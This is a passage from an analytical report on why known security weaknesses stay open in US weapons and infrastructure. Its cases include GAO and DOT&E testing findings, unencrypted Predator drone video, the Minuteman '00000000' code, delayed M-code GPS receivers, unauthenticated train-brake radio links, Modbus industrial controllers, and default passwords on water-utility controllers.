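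Five programmes cannot represent the whole department, but their contracts help explain how a weapon can arrive unprotected after the policy has changed. A contractor can meet every requirement in the contract and still deliver a weapon with an unencrypted link, which the government then has to pay to retrofit. The E-7A, a radar aircraft, is a recent example of the cost of adding security late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that, according to programme officials, the aircraft's software costs rose partly because the original estimate had left out security engineering.

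### Security tests on the fast track

The Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. To go faster, the department increasingly uses the middle tier of acquisition, which skips much of the usual process and is meant to produce a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. If schedule pressure makes programmes neglect security, the effect should be easiest to see in programmes that take this route.

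GAO's July 2026 assessment covered 104 of the department's most expensive programmes. It reported that fewer major programmes had completed key security assessments before the relevant programme events than a year earlier. Four of 19 fast-track programmes reported that they had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended assessments before moving to another acquisition route, compared with 3 of 12 the year before.

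The fall from 25 percent to 21 percent means very little, because it amounts to less than one of the 19 programmes. The low level in both years is more informative. Fifteen of the 19 did not report completing or planning the assessments in time, although some programmes planned other security tests for later. Department guidance recommended that timing but did not require it.

Two programmes to upgrade the B-52 bomber, one replacing its engines and the other its radar, plan, for example, to carry out two key security tests after production starts, when they will have less time and money to fix whatever the testers find. Officials from both programmes said the upgrades were urgent because the existing equipment was ageing. Officials from the engine programme said their production plan balanced risk and urgency, and pointed to extensive laboratory tests and to 18 months of flight testing before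 work starts on the first production aircraft.

The engine programme expected to enter development nearly two years late, and the radar programme expected to begin production about 31 months late. The extra time did not put the security tests ahead of production, perhaps because delays in the design also delay the tests. The engine programme's next security assessment was pushed back four months because its design review was late. A late programme may therefore be under just as much pressure as one that is on time, since its managers still have a production date to meet and the tests are still not ready to run.

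Staff shortages could explain some of these results equally well. Of the 48 programmes that GAO examined for good development practice, 40 reported workforce problems and 37 reported staff reductions. One programme office had lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. An office that short of staff might postpone a security test even without pressure to deliver faster.

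GAO asked programmes about "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every user and device, even those already inside its network. Most had no strategy for it, and one reason they gave was that the weapon had no network connectivity. That may be true of some weapons, but programme officials made a similar point about internet connections in 2018, when testers were already getting in by other routes.

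### Cuts to the independent test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to oversee weapon tests and report the results independently of the programmes. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop work the law did not require and to cut its staff. Its civilian posts fell from 126, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. The remaining staff told GAO they now had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well.

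The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell from 265 to 173, according to an August 2026 letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The letter draws on GAO's audit of the reorganisation. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* explains that some of the programmes removed had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. GAO concluded that the staff cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon to which this had already happened.

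Fast-track programmes receive especially little independent oversight. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. The letter also quotes a concern in GAO's audit that the services may be using the fast track to avoid operational testing. If they are, programmes are again avoiding tests, as some did before 2014. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee fast-track programmes.

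### What the test office still finds

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the most recent public results. The office judged whether 12 systems were survivable, meaning roughly able to withstand the threats they would meet in combat. Six were, four were not and two were only partly survivable, mainly because of vulnerability to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 percent, had been survivable.

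Half is better than 30 percent, but 12 systems are too few to establish an improvement. If the true rate were still 30 percent, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of six or more of the 12 passing. The rating also covers physical threats such as missiles, so it does not measure cybersecurity alone. The office lacked the data to judge at least one aspect of the system's performance in 10 of the 28 evaluations it published that year.

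Evaluators often lack data. DOT&E judged the adequacy of testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for the shortfalls was that programmes had fielded equipment early without operational testing. DOT&E also listed networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test, the same kind of restriction that GAO had described in 2018. It had too little data to evaluate whether even the collection of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations could withstand a cyberattack.

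The same annual report also describes gaps that system owners fixed. In some exercises the attacking team works alongside the system's defenders, an arrangement called purple teaming. Testers point out each weakness as they find it, and the owners fix some of them almost immediately. Navy ships that carried an embedded cyber defence team reported more of the simulated attacks on them, an increase that DOT&E attributed to the team and the response plans it had handed out. The office does not say how many gaps were closed in these exercises. The speed of the fixes during purple teaming suggests that poor communication between testers and owners causes some of the delays in fixing fielded systems.

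Outsiders may find this record harder to follow in future. By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

### How much the schedule explains

The clearest evidence that deadlines reduce testing comes from a programme to fit new sensors to the F-22 fighter. When a failed part delayed its first flight test, the programme planned to shorten flight testing so it could still finish its fast-track phase by September 2026. Officials told GAO that they were buying production hardware before testing was complete because the customer's need was urgent, and they acknowledged the risk. These were flight tests, however, and managers might treat security tests differently.

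The 2018 audit offers less direct evidence that deadlines led to security gaps. None of its examples involves a manager who admitted leaving a known weakness open to meet a deadline. Officials blamed a contractor, doubted the testers or said they had no requirement to meet. Deadlines may also have influenced them, because formal reviews held them to cost, schedule and performance, and for years the performance requirements did not include security. Under those rules, even a mild deadline could lead officials to neglect security.

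The department tested more weapons after 2014 without first giving programmes more time, which suggests that requirements matter a great deal. But its leaders were also paying more attention by then, and in late 2015 Congress ordered the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of each of its weapon systems by the end of 2019. More testing also does not mean that programmes fix more of the weaknesses testers find. None of these audits compares how many known weaknesses programmes fixed under tight and loose deadlines, the comparison that would best separate the effect of the schedule from that of the other causes.

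## Military case histories of drone video, nuclear locks and GPS receivers

Outsiders can trace three military security gaps from the first warning to the repair: the open video link on the Predator drone, the launch code of the Minuteman nuclear missile, and the military's dependence on GPS signals that an enemy can jam or fake. In each case, people in the armed forces knew about the weakness for more than ten years and kept the system in use. Outsiders cannot trace the gaps in GAO's 2018 audit this way because GAO did not name the weapons.

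### The Predator's open video link

The Predator is a remotely piloted aircraft that US forces flew over the Balkans in the 1990s and later over Iraq and Afghanistan. Its crew controls it over one radio link and receives its video over another. In his December 2009 essay *Intercepting Predator Video*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that the military had always encrypted the control link but had known since Bosnia that anyone who could receive the video signal could watch it.

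CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking* lists several early warnings that were public. In 1996 Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said the military was sharing Predator video through commercial satellite television technology, and he described it as an advantage that the video could reach "anybody who's in that downward receiving beam". In October 1999 an Air Force major, Jeffrey Stephenson, said in a presentation that the Predator used unencrypted links by design. He expected newer high-altitude drones to be capable of encryption. But the Pentagon decided that same year to end Darkstar, the drone the Air Force had hoped would replace the Predator, and the Predator stayed in service with its video unencrypted.

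In 2002 a British engineer who scanned satellite signals as a hobby came across a NATO video feed from Kosovo. The US military did little about it, according to CBS. Press reports later said that Joint Staff officers had discussed the open link in 2004 and 2005. A 2005 report for the CIA's director concluded that a relative of Saddam Hussein had probably downloaded drone video before the 2003 invasion.

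In late 2008, US troops in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held intercepted Predator video. They found more on other laptops in July 2009. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Isegoria's *Insurgents Have Not Hacked U.S. Drones* (2009), reported that the second find included "days and days and hours and hours of proof" that militants were intercepting and sharing the feeds. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* noted that officials had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone.

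The Journal's story, *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009), made the case famous by naming a $26 program, SkyGrabber, as one of the militants' tools. The laptops show that militants had the video but not how they got it, and SkyGrabber probably doesn't explain all the interceptions. As CBS described it, the program worked with a satellite dish and modem, so it could at most have captured video that a drone relayed by satellite. A Predator near its ground station transmits directly, and picking up that signal would take a different receiver.

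An unnamed defence official told reporters the same day that the problem had been "taken care of", according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). Other officials said, more accurately, that the upgrade would be slow because at least 600 unmanned aircraft were in use. In October 2012, four years into the retrofit, a source told Wired that only 30 to 50 percent of Predators and Reapers fully encrypted their transmissions (quoted in HotAir's *Most U.S. drones openly broadcast "secret" video feeds*). The Reaper, the Predator's successor, had gone into service with the same weakness.

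### Was the open link a mistake?

Schneier thought the military was probably right to leave the drone video unencrypted. Encrypting it is easy, but every aircraft and ground terminal then needs a matching secret key, which somebody has to produce, guard, deliver and destroy. The control link needs keys only for pilots at military bases, but the video's viewers include soldiers of several nationalities, many without security clearances, who use different terminals in places that change daily. If a key fails to arrive, a soldier under fire loses the picture. Schneier argued that an enemy gains little from random scraps of video without context, so encrypting the video could do more harm than leaving it open.

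The rules were part of the difficulty. The National Security Agency (NSA), which supplies the military's encryption, had designed its systems to defeat Soviet intelligence and offered nothing simpler. Schneier wanted commercial-grade encryption with keys that soldiers could carry in a pocket or read out over a telephone. That encryption would have been imperfect but good enough against militants with laptops.

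Readers found weak points in Schneier's argument. Chris Wysopal pointed out that the stream also carried the aircraft's altitude, latitude and longitude, which would give an eavesdropper much of the missing context. Nicholas Weaver thought satellite television had already solved the problem of managing keys, since each receiver has its own permanent key and the broadcaster cuts off any receiver that goes missing. A reader signing as Cerebus answered that a broadcaster has to know its subscribers, whereas the military often did not know who was receiving the video in coalition operations. Some receiving terminals were also forbidden to transmit, so they could not request a key.

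The open link was hard to excuse if commanders could have registered every terminal, because the television method would then have worked. Otherwise, any system that let unknown allies watch would have let militants watch too. Schneier admitted he lacked the information for a full analysis, and neither he nor CBS identified an operation that failed because of an interception.

According to the Journal, current and former military officials said a fix would have caused delays and raised the Predator's price (quoted in Willison, 2009). Some had also worried that encryption would slow the sharing of urgent information within the US military and with allies. The officials, unnamed in the passage, were speaking in 2009 about a choice made in the 1990s. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin guessed at similar reasons: cost, key management and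 the difficulty of encrypting video when engineers designed the aircraft.

Delay may explain why the first Predators flew with open video, but it cannot explain why the link was still open ten years later or why the Reaper had the same fault. Compatibility with terminals already in the field would explain the Reaper's open link, but that is an inference, and no official quoted in these accounts gave it as a reason.

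### Kennedy's locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and the Kennedy administration feared that an ally might seize one or that a psychotic person might try to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy held up further deliveries until plans for the locks were under way.

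Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to US forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out five options. The narrowest would have locked only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and be complete by August 1964. Wiesner called the cost relatively small and saw no threat to the weapons' reliability.

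The person at the top knew about this gap and paid to close it. Even so, locks spread slowly through the rest of the arsenal. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some tactical nuclear weapons still had none, and fitting locks to them took another two years.

### The Minuteman code

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the long-range missile the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for it until a feasibility report was ready, according to a summary of the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, defence secretary at the time, later recalled personally making sure that Minuteman got its locks.

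Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara in 2004 that the locks had been installed but everyone knew the combination. Blair (2004) recounts in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's missiles, had set the code to eight zeros. The launch checklist required crews to check that no other digits had been dialled in. McNamara replied: "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?"

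The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros. The Pentagon replied that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded with documents. The Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 directs that the code switches normally be set to 00000000, and by his account its launch checklist has no step for entering a different number. The March 1978 manual has such a step. Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 describes a project to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres so that crews would receive it only with a launch order, which implies that the code had been kept in the centres before then.

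These records support Blair's central point that crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. The denial may still be literally true if "used" refers only to a wartime launch, since there has never been one. The evidence for Blair's account of the motive is weaker. He wrote that Strategic Air Command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about locks interfering with an authorised one. He was well placed to hear such views, but he cites no document in which a commander gave that reason.

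Blair's two accounts also explain the 1977 change differently. In 2004 he mentioned his own warnings about terrorists, including an article he co-wrote in 1977. In 2015 he said the Air Force wanted to save money by using fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and need to sleep during shifts. That meant relaxing a safety rule that required two alert people to watch each other near nuclear controls, and real codes compensated for the change. The official history of the project also gives this explanation. The Air Force closed the gap at least partly because doing so helped it save on staff.

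Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years and that the Air Force had knowingly ignored it. If so, the two-person rule, the main safeguard that made a known code tolerable, was weaker than it was meant to be.

Bellovin objected to part of the story in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004). He explained that a permissive action link sits inside the weapon itself, whereas the Minuteman panel controlled the missile, so a thief who removed the warhead would not have to get past the panel. He also argued that permissive action links were meant to stop capture and misuse in Europe and had nothing to do with American launch officers. This last claim goes a little too far, because Wiesner's list of possible aims included stopping a psychotic individual and preventing unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces". But Wiesner was writing about weapons in NATO, so Bellovin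 is right that the Minuteman crews were not defying Kennedy's order.

Britain's WE.177 bomb, in service from 1966 to 1998, had no coded lock. The aircraft's ground crew enabled it with a cylindrical key like those used for vending machines, although each live bomb had its own key pattern. The British also forbade anyone to be alone with a weapon and controlled each transfer of custody. These measures protect against a lone intruder or a disturbed individual, but much less against a group of officers acting together.

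### Readiness against control

Nuclear commanders want a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise. Locks help prevent unauthorised use, but they may also stop a weapon from working when it is needed, because a code can be lost, garbled or late. Presidents have weighed these risks differently. According to Nuclear Secrecy, a historian's blog, Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons without calling Washington, in case they had no time. Kennedy moved towards tighter control.

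A commander and a president might disagree about the same lock, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lock cuts the yearly chance of an unauthorised launch from 100 in a million to 1 in a million. Suppose also that the chance of a genuine launch order is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the lock would block 1 in 100 of those orders. Over a million years, it would prevent 99 unauthorised launches and block 10 genuine ones. Installing it makes sense unless blocking a genuine launch is at least about ten times as bad as allowing an unauthorised one. A commander whose whole job is to guarantee retaliation may think it is, particularly if doubts about the missiles would make an enemy more likely to attack.

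The conflict between protection and readiness was smaller than it looked, however. In the White House papers of 1962, Wiesner observed that a headquarters able to send a launch order could also send the lock's number, and that it could release the number to the unit in a crisis if speed mattered more. Strategic Air Command adopted much the same arrangement in 1977. Crews had always needed an outside order to launch, so adding a code to the message made them only slightly more dependent on communications. Setting the switches to zeros gave up nearly all of the lock's protection for a small gain in readiness.

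The Predator's operators could not copy this solution so easily, because it relies on knowing exactly which crews to reach, as a missile command does. The drone's video had to reach whichever friendly forces were nearby.

### Replacing the military's GPS receivers

GPS receivers calculate their position from faint satellite signals, which an enemy can drown out (jamming) or fake (spoofing). Development of M-code, a more resistant military signal, began in 1999 because of concern that even the existing encrypted signal was vulnerable, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026). The first satellite able to broadcast M-code launched in 2005, and the Pentagon hoped forces would start using the signal in 2009.

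Most still cannot, because they need new receivers. GAO has estimated that the armed forces could need up to a million receivers for about 700 kinds of weapon system. By July 2026 the Army office in charge had fielded nearly 4,000, or 0.4 percent of a million, and planned to field another 2,000 by the end of September. Replacing a million in ten years would take 100,000 a year.

The receiver programme began in 2012 after an earlier effort failed. It produces electronic cards, one type for ground vehicles and another for aircraft and ships, which each service must build into its own equipment. GAO reported in July 2026 that the ground card was finished and in production, but that contractors were still fixing technical problems with the card for aircraft and ships. Tests at sea are due to start on a Navy destroyer in May 2027, nearly 22 years after the first satellite launch, but the Navy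 still has to find an available destroyer.

The Air Force had planned to test the aviation card first on the B-2 bomber, but after delays with the card, the Army's Gray Eagle drone replaced it. The card then fell short of the accuracy requirement for aircraft. Programme officials told GAO that the looser standard for older receivers was good enough for the mission, and the Pentagon's requirements council later agreed to adopt it. "It turned out we didn't actually need something better," Colonel Jameson Locklear, who runs the aviation receiver office, told reporters. The change affected accuracy, not resistance to jamming, so it did not reopen the security gap. It suggests that an overly strict accuracy standard had been delaying a needed protection.

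Fighters will get M-code receivers later. The Air Force expects those for the F-16 and F-22 to be ready for installation in fiscal year 2028 and first used operationally in fiscal year 2029. The Gray Eagle is the only Army unmanned aircraft that will get M-code, because small drones lack the room and power for it.

The ground system has done worse. A new control system called OCX was supposed to operate the full M-code signal. The Space Force accepted it from the contractor, Raytheon, in July 2025, despite known faults and after granting several waivers. Pentagon test officials supported that decision even though they considered the system's ability to survive a cyberattack a high-risk area. Tests with the rest of GPS then exposed extensive problems, and the Space Force cancelled OCX in April 2026 without putting it in charge of the satellites. By then the programme had spent more than 90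 percent of its money, including an estimated $3.2 billion for software. The Space Force will upgrade the old control system instead.

Switching costs do not explain the slow adoption of M-code very well. The satellites already broadcast the signal, and a pilot with a new receiver benefits whether or not anyone else has one, so M-code should have spread early. The main obstacles were that the cards were hard to build and even harder to fit to hundreds of different machines. Divided responsibility probably made this worse, since the Space Force developed the cards while the other services had to install them.

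### Which causes have evidence behind them

In the table, a reason is "documented" if officials gave it or if official records or programme reporting support it. It is "inferred" if a later writer proposed it or if it follows from the circumstances.

| Driver | Predator video | Minuteman code | M-code receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Documented: officials feared delay | No evidence | No evidence that a deadline caused the gap |
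| Cost | Documented: a higher price per aircraft | Documented only for the repair, which saved on crews | Inferred from the number of receivers |
| Backward compatibility | Inferred: terminals already in the field | No evidence | Documented: old receivers cannot use the signal |
| Ease of use | Documented: slower sharing with troops and allies | Inferred: Blair's account of fears about blocked launches | Documented for small drones |
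| Missing requirement | Inferred: designers planned for open links | Documented: Kennedy's order left Minuteman out | None missing |
| Disbelief in the threat | Inferred from ignored warnings | Inferred by Blair | No evidence; concern about jamming started the programme |
| Technical difficulty | Inferred by Bellovin | No evidence | Documented: repeated faults in cards and software |

Technical difficulty, which is not among the six usual explanations, accounts for more of the M-code delay than any of them. It explains little of the delay in changing the Minuteman code. That change needed new panels and a new procedure, but the Air Force managed both once it had a reason of its own.

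Schedule pressure is documented as a reason for leaving a known security gap only in the Predator case, and that evidence comes from unnamed officials looking back in 2009. Ease of use is a somewhat better supported explanation, because it appears in more than one case and, unlike a launch date, still matters once the system is in service.

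## Case histories from railways, industrial controls and air traffic

The armed forces own their GPS receivers and can order their units to replace them. Railways, water utilities and airlines have less freedom, because their equipment has to work with equipment owned by other companies and sometimes other countries. Closing a security gap may mean rewriting a shared standard before anyone can buy a new device.

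The standards for freight train radios, many industrial controllers and aircraft position reports have the same weakness. Each message carries a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the message, which lets the receiver detect errors caused by radio noise or a bad cable. But anyone can calculate a checksum, so it does not prove who sent the message.

### The radio link on US freight trains

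The last car of a US freight train carries a device that measures air pressure in the brake line and reports it by radio to a second device in the locomotive. The pair replaced the caboose, the car from which crew members used to watch the rear of the train. The rear device reports about every 40 seconds, and immediately if the train's status changes (Stephens, 2025, *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*). The locomotive can also command it to apply the brakes from the rear.

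The rear device cannot reliably verify that a command came from its own locomotive. In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed this weakness in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-1727. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns that an attacker could send false brake commands, which might stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. CISA rated the severity 8.1 out of 10, or 7.2 on a newer version of the scale. It knew of no attacks that had used the weakness, which could not be exploited over the internet.

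Neil Smith, one of two researchers CISA credited, found the weakness in 2012 while working with a predecessor of the agency. In SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, Smith says he and the government team spent several years trying to get a fix from the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade group whose standards committee maintains the protocol. He says the association did not consider laboratory results enough and wanted real-world proof. Jacobs's *US rail industry still exposed to decade-old hacking threat, experts warn* reports his complaint that the association would not authorise the tests that could have supplied this proof.

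The dispute became public in 2016, when the Boston Review published an article based on Smith's findings that accused the industry of putting profits before safety. Fortune's *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2016) reported that the association called the article inaccurate. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025), the association's security chief, Tom Farmer, argued that the industry had never experienced "a cyber-driven derailment" outside a test. In 2018 Eric Reuter, the other researcher CISA credited, found the same weakness and presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON.

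Smith submitted his findings again in 2024. This time the association replied that the problem was not major and that the devices were nearing the end of their life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Security vulnerability on U.S. trains that let anyone activate the brakes*. Smith has since learned that someone else had reported the weakness to the association in 2005.

Much of this history comes from Smith, who had been arguing with the association for years. But Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that people in the rail sector had "understood and monitored" the weakness for over a decade. The weakness in the link was therefore known, even if Smith is wrong about some details.

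### The railways' case for waiting

Smith and Butera disagree about how much damage an attacker could do. Smith said that someone with less than $500 of equipment could cause derailments or shut down the national railway system. Butera replied that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, and that a widespread attack would probably take many people across the country. CISA's own advisory rates the attack as low in complexity, which supports Smith on attacks against a single train. Butera's argument is stronger on a national shutdown, because a radio signal reaches only trains within range.

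A 2023 incident in Poland supports a middle position. Attackers broadcast stop commands over an open railway radio frequency and disrupted 20 trains. The Polish system differs from the American one, and SecurityWeek mentions no derailment. But the incident shows that people will attack an open railway link when they have a reason to, which weakens Farmer's argument that the lack of past attacks made action unnecessary.

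The association's point about the age of the devices was more reasonable, because an expensive retrofit isn't worth it for equipment that will be scrapped in a year or two. The argument gets weaker the longer the replacements take to arrive.

### When the replacements will arrive

The association chose a new protocol in April 2025, three months before CISA published its advisory. Tom's Hardware's claim that the association refused to act until the advisory appeared is therefore not quite right, although FDD says CISA had been pressing the association to act.

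Ondas (2025), the supplier that led development of the new protocol, promoted it largely as a way to run longer trains. It said the protocol would keep the two ends of a train in more reliable contact, with less delay, and improve security. The railways may therefore close the security gap through an upgrade they wanted for other reasons, much as the Air Force changed its Minuteman codes partly to save on crews.

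The schedule has already slipped. In April 2025 Ondas expected upgrades to begin in 2026. That July, Smith told Cybersecurity Dive that the new systems would not be ready until 2027 at the earliest. Ondas (2026) said in March that it expected to have complete specifications by the end of 2026 and product rollouts in 2027. The company's November highlights, reproduced in Earnings Whispers' *Ondas Beat Expectations, Sees Revenue Above Estimates* (2026), cover drones, defence contracts and acquisitions, and give no newer date for the railways.

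Ondas counts more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear devices, or about 70,000 units. Smith estimates that replacing them all could take more than five years and cost more than $7 billion, according to FDD. These figures imply roughly $100,000 per unit and 14,000 replacements a year. The slower rates in the table are assumptions.

| Units replaced per year | Years to replace 70,000 | Finished, if work starts in January 2027 |
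|---|---|---|
| 14,000 (implied by Smith's five years) | 5 | End of 2031 |
| 7,000 (half that rate) | 10 | End of 2036 |
| 4,667 (replacement only as devices wear out, after 15 years) | 15 | End of 2041 |

Even the fastest of these schedules ends 26 years after the 2005 report and 19 years after Smith's discovery. It also ends about seven years after the association described the devices as nearing the end of their life, which is a long time to leave a gap open for that reason.

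The cost is less certain than the timetable. A price of $100,000 per radio unit seems high, even including installation and the time a locomotive spends out of service. At $10,000 per unit, replacing them all would cost $700 million. Both published estimates also come from interested parties, since Ondas hopes to sell the new equipment and Smith has long campaigned to have the old equipment replaced.

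An earlier railway retrofit suggests that five years is optimistic. In 2008 Congress ordered railways to install positive train control, which stops a train automatically before certain kinds of accident, by the end of 2015. They finished in December 2020, 12 years after the law passed. That job was harder because it also needed equipment beside the track, but it had a legal deadline, which the new radio link appears to lack.

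As with an army's encrypted radios, replacing half the devices may not protect half the trains, because some trains will have a new device at one end and an old one at the other. If the new devices accept old-style commands so that mixed pairs still work, an attacker could keep using those commands until the railways disable them. A railway could avoid some mixed pairs by matching new devices with each other, but that is harder when locomotives and trains pass between companies.

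### Why the train link stayed open

No manufacturer or railway fixed the link alone because the fix required coordination. CISA lists affected devices from three manufacturers, Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics, which all use the same protocol. A manufacturer that added authentication on its own would have sold a device that could not work with its competitors' equipment. Siemens told customers that the weakness was in the protocol, that it planned no software fix and that it could offer no specific countermeasures for its products. CISA's general advice to use firewalls and keep equipment off the internet offers little protection, because an attacker would transmit directly to the train.

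But the railways already had a body that could coordinate a change. The association's own committee maintains the protocol and could have begun work on a replacement in 2012. The best explanation for the late start is that the association did not believe in the threat. It asked for real-world proof, pointed to the absence of derailments and later played the problem down. The difficulty of coordinating the change explains much of the delay since 2025.

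Cost may have contributed to the disbelief, although the association did not use it as an argument in any of its reported replies. By Smith's figures, the work would cost $1.4 billion a year. The association says the freight railways together spend more than $20 billion a year on their networks, so they could probably afford the work, but the expense would be noticeable.

### Why industrial controllers obey any sender

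Factories, power grids and waterworks rely on programmable logic controllers, computers that read sensors and operate pumps, valves and switches. Many of these controllers use Modbus, a protocol that Modicon introduced in 1979. A basic Modbus message contains the receiving device's address, a code for the action, any data the action needs and a checksum. It has no field for a password or any other proof of identity, so a controller carries out any correctly formed message it receives.

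That design was sensible in 1979 because the controllers sat on a dedicated cable inside a plant. Anyone who could send them a message was already in the building and could usually have turned the valve by hand. Later, engineers began sending the same messages over ordinary computer networks, which plants connected to offices and sometimes to the internet. This let far more people send messages to the controllers.

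DNP3, which dates from 1993, connects control centres with remote sites such as electrical substations. Its messages include the sender's address, but the sender fills it in and can forge it. The 2012 version of the standard includes optional authentication. With it, a substation that receives an important command replies with a random challenge. The control centre combines the challenge with a secret key that both sides hold and sends back the result. The substation does the same calculation and carries out the command only if the results match. An eavesdropper cannot reuse an old answer, because the next challenge will be different.

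Modbus also gained a secure version in 2018, which encrypts each connection with the same kind of encryption that protects websites. Neither improvement helps until both ends of a link support it and somebody manages the keys. NIST's guide to industrial security puts the life of a typical control component at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five years for office equipment. A controller bought in 2017, a year before secure Modbus appeared, could still be in service in 2032.

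Some owners have good reasons to wait. If a key expires or a server fails, authentication can lock an operator out of a pump during an emergency. Replacing a controller may also mean shutting down the process it runs. An owner can instead isolate the controllers on a separate network and add a device that checks each sender before a message reaches them. This is a reasonable substitute as long as the controllers stay isolated.

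In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, an industrial security firm, linked the attack to malware it named FrostyGoop, which sent ordinary Modbus commands to the heating controllers. The Modbus protocol had no authentication, so once the attackers had reached the network, they could send these commands without credentials.

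### OT:ICEFALL and the certified products

In June 2022 the security firm Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of weaknesses that manufacturers had built into operational technology (OT), the equipment that controls physical processes. OT:ICEFALL reported 56 vulnerabilities in products from 10 manufacturers, including control protocols without authentication, login schemes that attackers could bypass and updates that a device would install without checking their origin. About 38 percent of the vulnerabilities could expose login details, and 21 percent could let an attacker alter a device's built-in software.

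The study came ten years after Project Basecamp, in which researchers had demonstrated similar weaknesses in widely used controllers. Manufacturers therefore had plenty of warning about the general problem, but their customers often had less. Forescout complained that design weaknesses often had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because manufacturers and researchers treated them as a normal feature of the equipment. An owner who searched the catalogue for a controller might find nothing and conclude that it was safe. This resembles the normalisation that Vaughan described at NASA, except that here one group had grown used to the danger while another bore much of it.

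Of the product families Forescout found to be affected, 74 percent had some form of security certification. Forescout blamed narrow certificates, vague definitions of security, and testing that checks whether a security function is present without a serious attempt to defeat it. A login screen can pass such a test even if an attacker can bypass it.

The 74 percent figure covers only products with these flaws, so it cannot show whether certification makes them less likely. Certified products would be less likely to have them if more than 74 percent of unaffected products were also certified, and more likely if fewer were. Forescout also chose which products to examine and sells tools for monitoring industrial networks. The study is still good evidence that buyers cannot treat a certificate as proof that a product has basic protections.

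Coordination problems explain the weak protocols better than cost or disbelief does, at least in plants that mix equipment from several manufacturers. They don't adequately explain weak login schemes that one manufacturer designed for its own product. The market for lemons explains those better, because a buyer who relies on a certificate cannot reward the manufacturer that did the work properly.

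### The water utilities' default password

On 25 November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a booster station belonging to the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station maintained water pressure for two nearby townships. The controller's screen displayed a message against Israel, because the manufacturer, Unitronics, is Israeli. Staff switched to manual operation, and the authority reported no danger to the drinking water.

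CISA, the FBI and other agencies attributed the attack to a group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The same group broke into Unitronics controllers elsewhere, and the agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 at US water and wastewater facilities. The attackers probably found controllers that were connected to the internet and still had the manufacturer's default password. In Ireland, an attack on the same make of controller cut off water to about 160 households for two days.

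A utility could have changed the password in minutes, without new equipment or anyone else's agreement, so none of the delays that affected the train link applies here. It could also have disconnected the controller from the open internet. In December 2023, Unitronics released a software update that required users to change the default password. Since it did this within weeks of the attack, it could probably have done it years earlier.

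Unitronics knew about the default password because it had chosen it. It is less clear whether each utility knew. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and many have no security specialist. An operator may have relied on the contractor who installed the controller, while the contractor assumed that the operator would change the password. In that case, nobody at the utility accepted the risk in the strict sense, even though the manufacturer had left them to deal with it.

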